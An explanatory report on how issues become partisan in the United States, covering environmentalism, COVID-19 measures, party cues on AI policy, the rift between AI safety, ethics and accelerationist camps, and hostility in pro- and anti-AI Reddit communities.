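Environmental protection went from one of the least divisive subjects in American politics to one of the most. Jeffrey Heninger traced the change for AI Impacts, a group that mostly studies the future of AI. The polling in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* starts in 1974. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Support for more spending rose in both parties during the 1980s, but more among Republicans, closing the gap by the end of the decade. In 1990, more than 70% of each party wanted more spending, according to *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*

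Leaders agreed too. Ronald Reagan praised the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. George H. W. Bush's administration supported the United Nations climate convention of 1992.

Heninger attributes the split to alliances that formed on each side. Al Gore was the central figure on the Democratic side. As a congressman in the 1980s, he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups took up climate change as a main cause after the hot, dry summer of 1988. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, organizations such as the Sierra Club, which had mostly stayed out of party contests, endorsed them. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight climate policy. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money and published work that cast doubt on climate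 science. The Marshall Institute began doing so in 1991, but most of the others took no public position until the mid-1990s.

Two political fights then gave each party's ordinary supporters clear cues. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax so unpopular that Congress dropped it. Republicans campaigned against it, among other things, and in 1994 won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years. Before the 1997 climate summit in Kyoto, the Senate voted unanimously to reject any treaty that restricted rich countries and exempted developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto anyway and helped to save a treaty with those terms. Researchers who surveyed Americans before and after the public debate over Kyoto found almost the same overall support for action on climate change, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans had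 moved away from it.

The gap kept growing after that, from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021 on a similar Gallup question. Polls in swing states in 2011 closely matched Zaller's polarization effect. Democrats and Republicans who said they knew little about climate change held similar views. Among people with more knowledge and education, Democrats were more worried and Republicans less.

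Republicans responded to cues from Democratic leaders as well as from their own. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls with an analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism about climate change rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether cues caused the change. They conclude that Republicans were partly reacting against Democrats. A cause can therefore lose support in one party because a well-known member of the other has adopted it.

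Heninger thinks that different choices could have kept the environment a bipartisan issue, and his best evidence comes from abroad. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven had no significant partisan gap on climate change, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. South Korea and France are about as partisan as the United States overall, but their parties hardly differ on climate change. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, accepts that the polarization happened and that Gore and Clinton may have contributed, but sees little evidence that the environmental movement could have prevented it. The critic suggests that a clash was inevitable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had incompatible interests, both were strong enough to win over a party, and the first policies that seriously threatened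 the companies' profits arrived in the 1990s.

The critic's theory explains why leaders chose opposite sides, and cue theory explains why voters followed, so both could be right. Britain is evidence against the claim that the split was inevitable, since it has large oil companies and its parties did not divide. Still, an industry may be able to attach itself to one party unusually easily in the United States. If so, the risk of a partisan split over AI would rise when safety measures start to cost the largest developers serious money.

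Becoming partisan made it harder for the environmental movement to win votes in Congress. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but declined to ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

### How COVID-19 measures became partisan

The same change from shared worry to partisan position took months during the pandemic. In March 2020, about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings, and similar shares approved of restricting travel. By the autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures, along with ten experiments conducted with 85,191 Americans between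 2020 and 2022 to find out which messages united people and which divided them.

In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, researchers asked people how likely they were to get one that was safe and free. About two-thirds of those who saw no endorsement said they probably would. Other respondents read that a person or institution had endorsed the vaccine. When the endorser was Donald Trump, willingness fell by 9 points on average, falling among Democrats but rising among strong Republicans. When it was Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, willingness rose by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, Fauci's endorsement offset the drop caused by Trump's.

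In April 2021 the researchers repeated the test on people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 10 and 11 points respectively, and the effect was negative in both parties. Fauci's endorsement no longer helped. That may be because Trump had publicly attacked him by then, but the people still unvaccinated were also a different group from the public of October 2020.

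Messages without a politician did not divide people by party. In June 2021, the researchers told some respondents that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, recommended masks indoors only for unvaccinated people. Support for that policy rose by 6 points, with about the same increase among strong Democrats, strong Republicans and everyone in between. Facts about the virus and the vaccines either shifted all groups by similar amounts or had no effect. This evidence is less firm, because in two of the five information experiments the researchers could not rule out a difference of 10 points or more between the parties. All ten experiments measured stated intentions or opinions, not behaviour, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses.

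These experiments began after the partisan divide had opened, so they cannot show what caused it. They do show that a president's name could divide people over a vaccine that most of them wanted. The worrying detail for AI is that Trump endorsed the vaccine, and his endorsement reduced support for it among Democrats.

### AI before the parties chose sides

AI policy started out bipartisan. According to *How new issues become polarized*, members of Congress from both parties worked together on it from 2017 to 2022 through House and Senate caucuses. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some of which won bipartisan support in both Republican and Democratic states. The article warns that such cooperation on a new issue may erode unless politicians work to preserve it.

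Local officials differed by party, but the gap showed some sign of narrowing. In surveys of American local officials, the share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, a larger increase than among Democrats, who remained more supportive. The share of all officials who expected AI to have a negative overall impact also rose, from 35% to 55%. Worry alone seems to have pushed officials of both parties in the same direction at a time when party leaders were saying little about AI.

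By late 2024 AI had not become a major dividing line. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to find out why with a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which ended just before the American presidential election. In a control group of 3,304 people, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. Voters seemed ready to be mobilized, but parties barely mentioned the issue.

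The other respondents read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Everyone then answered questions about policy and chose whether to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows each statement's effect, in percentage points, compared with reading none.

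| Respondent's answer | Optimistic statement | Pessimistic statement | Balanced statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +12.1 | +5.5 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | No significant effect | −3.5 |

The statements changed opinions in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to act, and two made them less willing. The statements also drew people towards the middle. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the optimistic or the balanced statement were more likely than the control group to choose the balanced petition. Each statement mostly affected people who had initially disagreed with it. The optimistic one, for instance, reduced the demand for intervention only among pessimists. Results were similar in all three countries and did not differ significantly by political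 ideology, but opinion became more polarized among people over 65, people in jobs highly exposed to AI, and people who were neither working nor studying.

Battiston and colleagues argue that politicians act sensibly when they avoid the issue of AI. A party gains from a message that excites its own supporters, but messages about AI calmed people down. Nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from AI, so a party cannot tell which voters to court. The usual remedies do not help either, because the pessimistic message made people more worried about jobs but did not raise support for redistribution more than the other statements did.

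This explanation may not hold for long. Battiston and colleagues varied the politician's argument but not the politician's party, so their experiment tested persuasion and barely tested party cues. In the COVID-19 experiments, arguments brought the parties closer together, while Trump's name drove them apart. The moderating effect Battiston and colleagues found is therefore what we would expect from arguments, and we cannot infer from it how Republicans would react to the same words from Trump. The statements were also about jobs, and a dispute over catastrophic risk could go differently. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

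### The cues that leaders are sending

Leaders have since become much more vocal about AI, but they do not agree with others in their own party. Trump sent the strongest cue among Republicans in December 2025, when he ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order defined the sides for the midterm elections. It also put Trump at odds with most elected Republicans, since Congress had almost unanimously defeated an earlier attempt to stop state regulation. Sanders and Schneier think the order could divide Trump's MAGA coalition because it favours technology companies over the populist voters he courts. Some of those voters have joined progressives in campaigning against local data centres.

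Other prominent Republicans have sent cues in both directions. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That autumn Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to make developers of advanced AI submit to risk evaluations. Republicans in Congress also disagree about what a federal law should contain. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, who is known to work closely with the industry, was reportedly discussing a framework with the White House, while Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a large proposal of her own.

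Democrats are divided as well. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, called for a halt to new data centres, which many Democratic governors competing for investment do not support. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a Democratic legislator's AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one by the same legislator a year later.

Republicans who want to follow their party on AI can thus find a leader who supports almost any position, and so can Democrats. The theory predicts little polarization here, because attentive supporters receive conflicting messages from people they trust. One poll fits that prediction. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release. It did so a few weeks after Trump signed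 an order on June 2, 2026, that relied on voluntary action by developers. Support for the review was 76% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll may overstate support, but the 12-point gap is smaller than most of those in independent polls on regulation.

The signs of cue-taking are clearer when a question does mention a politician or a company close to one. Annenberg's 65-point gap on whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump is one example, and the growing difference between the parties' opinions of OpenAI may be another. But neither comes from an experiment. Answers to the Harris question partly reflected past votes, and views of OpenAI could have changed for reasons unrelated to Trump.

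A direct test of party cues would describe an AI policy to a sample of people and tell a random half of them that Trump, or the Democratic leadership, supports it. No published experiment appears to have done this. The economist Siyu Wang registered a related trial in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, but it tests the effect of identity, not party cues. Wang (2026) planned to randomly assign 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity, or neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI, and give their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If their answers depend on which identity they have in mind, politicians could change opinion on AI by choosing which one to appeal to.

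Data collection was due to end on November 1, 2026, and the registry listed no results in late October. Wang calculates that the sample is large enough to reliably detect only differences between two groups of at least about 0.25 standard deviations. The largest change in demand for intervention that Battiston and colleagues found was 6.7 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, so Wang's trial could easily miss an effect of that size.

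## How AI researchers and commentators divide

Party leaders have sent voters mixed signals about AI, but researchers, investors and commentators had already split into rival camps by 2023. They argue mostly in English and about American companies, although researchers publish at international conferences.

### What each camp believes

Concern about losing control of AI and concern about the harm it does today come from different academic traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that people could not control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Researchers later turned this fear into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in the goal its designers gave it. AI ethics grew out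 of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. When an AI system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher tends to look at inequalities in the society that built and used the system.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps. The safety manifesto comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute argues that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals "will be able to destroy us", and it wants governments to halt or strictly control the development of such systems. The manifesto for critics of present harms comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. That institute wants technology that marginalised communities help to create, and it defends people's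 right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

The accelerationist text was a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. He sees regulators and sceptics as obstacles. Manifestos exaggerate differences, and many people in each camp hold milder views.

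### How they became rivals

The tension between safety and ethics researchers was several years old when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023. It called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Brookings quotes one of the letter's questions, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. These researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

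Two months later, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Nature* soon published an editorial in response, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The executives' signatures made ethics researchers suspicious. As Bristow and colleagues explain, talk of extinction can help a company by making its products seem powerful, attracting investors and staff, and letting it support rules for hypothetical systems while avoiding rules for the ones it sells.

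By then the two camps were questioning each other's motives as well as arguments. Ethics researchers called the safety camp a narrow group of privileged people who put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. The linguist Emily Bender argued that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. Some critics traced the whole safety agenda to eugenics. Safety researchers complained that their critics relied on insults, such as "spicy autocorrect" for language models, and never showed why humans could not lose control of AI. To them, working only on present harms was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Both camps felt that taking up their cause had hurt them professionally. Bristow and colleagues thought the subject so sensitive that they withheld some references to protect individuals.

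Accelerationists treated the feuding safety and ethics camps as one opponent. Arnold and Toner (2024) point out in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy". The grouping makes sense to someone who opposes most restrictions. Safety and ethics researchers both think companies neglect the risks of their products, and Arnold and Toner list policies both could support, including independent audits, public tracking of AI incidents and clear liability for harm.

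Bristow and colleagues think safety researchers and ethics researchers differ mainly over how likely it is that AI will become impossible to control. People who think this is likely give it priority, while people who think it is nearly impossible see any money spent on it as wasted. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

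It is less clear whether the camps match the political parties. Arnold and Toner see a resemblance, because ethics researchers share many concerns with the American left and many safety advocates are closer to libertarians or national security hawks. Bristow and colleagues point out that the left and the right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

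### How separate the researchers are

Open letters and editorials show that prominent people disagree, but not whether ordinary researchers work separately. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They labeled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and analyzed collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

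The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, calculated here as the share of co-author links that connect two people from the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so same-field links made up 277 of the 377 links involving a safety researcher and 491 of all 591 links.

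If field had no influence on who worked with whom, about half of the links would fall within a field, because the two fields are similar in size. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, which are randomized versions of it. One kept every link but shuffled the authors' field labels, and the other kept each author's number of links but changed whom those links led to. After 1,000 runs of each, they concluded that chance was very unlikely to produce homophily as high as the real figure.

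The 83.1% figure still overstates the division. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count toward both of their labels, so the method builds in some similarity. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so comparing the figure with the shuffled result does not correct for it. Under a strict reading of the definitions, a pure safety author also cannot have written a paper with a pure ethics author. The links between the fields must therefore involve mixed authors, who are 51% of the 4,564 and whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side. The figure shows that researchers mostly write with people who lean the same way, not that four in five collaborations are between specialists in one field.

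Keywords are also a crude way of sorting papers. The safety list includes "explainability" and "AI transparency", and the ethics list includes plain "transparency", though researchers in both fields study how to make AI decisions understandable.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the results table is about authors. In that table, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the field labels were shuffled, the share was almost as high, at 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network whatever their field, so the finding is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

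Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, papers that authors post online before or instead of peer review, although much safety research appears only as preprints. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included them in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged,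 meaning they barely discussed the other field. Of the rest, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns without examining them closely, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and only 32 attacked the other field, roughly 26 of them ethics papers.

These scores are uncertain. The researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model, and reached substantial agreement only after reading its reasons and revising some of their own judgements. But 95.4% is too large for this uncertainty to change the main result. The public quarrel seems to involve a small minority, while most researchers ignore the other field. Neither study covers the accelerationists.

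### Forecasts, causes and values

The two camps could disagree about the facts, the future or what matters. To find out which, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests said about AI's risks on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, between 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarized each guest's views and broke them into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types.

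| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | How things are or were | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | If many groups build AI, good systems can stop rogue ones |
| Definitional | What something is or counts as | Permanent control of superintelligence is a "perpetual safety machine" |
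| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI |

The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but did not state. They then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never debated each other.

In one comparison, the optimist is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who says the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to become more capable step by step, so engineers can add guardrails along the way, just as they made turbojets safer over decades. The pessimist, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, thinks permanent control of AI is as impossible as perpetual motion, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a century or more while the system rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people.

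The models identified seven points on which LeCun's and Yampolskiy's premises conflict, then checked whether each would disappear if the two men settled one of the others. Four, including the dispute over guardrails, would supposedly disappear if they agreed on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually. That forecast is one of three root disagreements. The others are a causal one, about whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and a factual one, about whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to AI. On both of these, Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

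Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether humanity could recover from a failure. These may not be the only sources of their dispute, because Yampolskiy also thinks that nobody can fully verify a system that modifies itself, which would be a problem even if AI improved slowly.

Koçak and colleagues repeated the comparison for thousands of pairs of arguments. The table gives each premise type's share of the disagreements and, in brackets, its share of the premises. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the two numbers would match.

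| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

The figures are for root disagreements, except the 33% for values in the companionship debate, which covers all disagreements. Forecasts and causal claims account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk and more than four-fifths of those on jobs. Values and definitions matter more on AI companionship, since people who agree that a chatbot reduces loneliness can still disagree about whether it offers real human connection. But causal claims were still the largest category in that debate, and it contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the higher share of value disagreements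 could be due to chance.

One host chose all the speakers, and people may argue differently elsewhere. The finding that few disagreements concern values depends heavily on what the models inferred, because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared them with model-written summaries rather than the interviews.

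### A face-to-face attempt to settle the dispute

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%.

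Neither group moved far toward the other. Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their result, because its participants also differed mainly in their forecasts and their understanding of causes. Months of discussion should have given any hidden moral differences time to surface.

The collaboration did not settle which group was right, or why specialists and forecasters differed so much. Specialists may understand the technology better, or people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks, and 22 people are too few to tell. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence about experts with moderate views. Part of the gap may be about timing, since even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI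 risk* (2024).

This disagreement is about forecasts, which evidence can eventually settle, so it is more hopeful than a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues warn, however, that it could become a conflict of identity, in which evidence that AI was improving gradually or suddenly might no longer change anyone's mind.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The ethics camp's best-known charge against the safety camp is that talking about extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. This charge does not depend on whether extinction is likely. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* lists regulators, the public and AI researchers among those this talk could distract, and surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the problems they might neglect.

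*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from AI's present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

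On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
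| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. The only decrease, in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in June. Only the February increase was significant after this adjustment. In the June study, all groups considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

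The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about discrimination or job losses, at least straight away. They cannot show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas newspapers with limited front-page space and regulators with fixed budgets have to prioritize. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

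Critics can therefore accept the experimental result and still argue that existential-risk talk distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, comes closest to a direct reply. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) still argues that existential-risk talk diverts policy attention and money.

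In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give the fullest account of how this might happen. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and describe a fellowship it funded that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

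Loi and colleagues also object to the reasoning behind such spending. By that reasoning, if preventing extinction protects countless future generations, even a 1% chance of success can outweigh any benefit to people alive now. They argue that anyone who reasons this way will always put present harms second. The objection is weaker against people who expect a catastrophe within decades, because they are also worried about people alive today.

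None of this shows that money or attention moved. A foundation concerned mainly with extinction might not otherwise have funded research on discrimination, and some safety researchers dispute that their side has more resources. Heinrich's example also does not show that the safety camp took over the agenda. According to Arnold and Toner, the senators' forums ended with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, which the industry wanted. Arnold and Toner blame the feud, arguing that technology lobbyists faced less opposition because advocates of regulation were busy attacking each other.

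## How online communities turn opinions into sides

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly ignore each other, but supporters and opponents of AI pay close attention to each other on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. Some subreddits exist to oppose AI (such as r/antiai), some to defend it (such as r/DefendingAIArt), and some to host the argument (such as r/aiwars). Nobody knows which countries the posters live in, but the participants in the social media feed experiments described below were Americans.

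### Names and membership rules

Joining r/antiai is a public way of taking a side in the argument about AI. The subreddit's first post dates from March 2025, and it received 47,035 posts in 15 months, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

Opponents of AI call people who promote it "AI bros", people attached to chatbots "cogsuckers" and AI systems "clankers". Supporters call their opponents "antis" or "luddites". The names for people treat an opinion as membership of a group. A court ruling or a licensing deal could change someone's view that image generators infringe copyright, but once that person is called an "anti", readers can hold the behaviour of the group's rudest members against them.

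Rules about what members may post also separate the sides. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes how these rules vary among creative communities on Reddit. Some ban all AI-generated artwork. Others allow it within limits, such as one AI post per user per week, or forbid debates about whether AI art is art. The subreddit r/aiArt forbids members to question whether an image came from an AI tool, and r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated work.

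Many of these rules probably began as routine moderation. *AI Rules?* (2024) reports that moderators often wrote them after problems with AI posts in their own communities, and that some removed AI images and ChatGPT text simply as "low effort" content. So a ban is an imperfect guide to what a community's members believe, but it can still push people who make AI art towards communities founded to defend it.

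Some moderators ban people for belonging to an opposing community. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026, a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it did not use a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Both sides have also tried to use moderation on Reddit or other platforms against each other. AI supporters have called for coordinated voting and for reporting AI opponents to Reddit's administrators. AI opponents have described reporting AI images as spam and re-uploading AI videos to set off copyright detection. Zhang and colleagues found only ten posts that proposed or described such tactics, five from each side. Their keyword search missed most actions that did not involve a named tool, so nobody knows how common the tactics are.

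### Measuring hostility on Reddit

Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, posted between ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and June 15, 2026. They looked for communities in conflict over AI by searching Reddit and following links between subreddits. A community qualified if its name or description stated a purpose of supporting, opposing or debating AI or, when that was unclear, if at least 11 of 20 sampled posts concerned the conflict. They found 15 anti-AI communities, four pro-AI ones and two mixed ones. For comparison, they added four large general communities: r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/singularity.

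Most of the 17 search terms were phrases that opponents of AI would use, such as "ban AI", "AI art theft" and "clanker". This may have skewed the sample and may partly explain why anti-AI communities outnumber pro-AI ones by almost four to one.

The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive a reader out of the discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI system or company did not count unless it became insulting. Three researchers independently labelled 766 posts by this standard and then settled their disagreements, marking 112 as toxic. Before discussion, their agreement on posts from the communities in conflict was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

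They then compared eight language models with the human labels and picked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to label the rest. It caught 88 of the 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. It tended to miss sarcasm and to mistake swearing about AI products for toxicity. In the communities in conflict, it missed 22 toxic posts and flagged 25 harmless ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so the overall rate there is more reliable than the label on any single post.

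| Communities | Posts labelled | Toxic posts | Main targets of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| All in conflict | 64,776 | 30.0% | |
| General AI | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The communities in conflict accounted for 19% of the labelled posts but 62% of the toxic ones. The gap remained when the researchers left out each community in turn, so it does not depend on any single one. In the general communities, the model flagged 3.1% of the sampled posts as toxic and human labellers flagged 1.8%. The model therefore seems to have overestimated toxicity there, and the true gap may be wider.

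Supporters of AI are not necessarily ruder than opponents. One subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, produced 94.3% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI communities combined. When Zhang and colleagues treated each community as a single observation, they found no significant difference in toxicity between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups.

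The targets of toxic posts are better evidence of an identity conflict than the rate of toxicity is. People can hate a technology without dividing into camps, and some of the smaller anti-AI communities do. In r/clankers, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked AI systems. In the three largest anti-AI communities, including r/antiai, the usual target was people who support AI. One post, as the researchers paraphrase it, called AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists". The model often disagreed with the human labellers about a post's exact target, but it confused the two sides in only five of the 88 toxic posts it detected.

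### More posts at the same level of hostility

The number of labelled posts in the communities in conflict grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The toxicity rate there rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off, staying between 26.7% and 35.2% every month. In the general communities, the rate never reached 8%.

Major AI news brought in many more posts without changing the toxicity rate much. In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, and users posted large numbers of pictures online in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Posts in the communities in conflict rose by 141% that month, while their toxicity rate stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April. Members therefore had more than twice as many toxic posts to read.

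The steadiness has at least two possible explanations. Newcomers may copy how a community talks, which would fit earlier research, cited by Zhang and colleagues, showing that each political subreddit keeps its own norms on toxicity. Or these communities may attract people who are already angry. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not cover the same communities throughout, because r/antiai, which supplied about a third of the labelled posts from communities in conflict, did not exist before March 2025.

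### What the Reddit figures leave out

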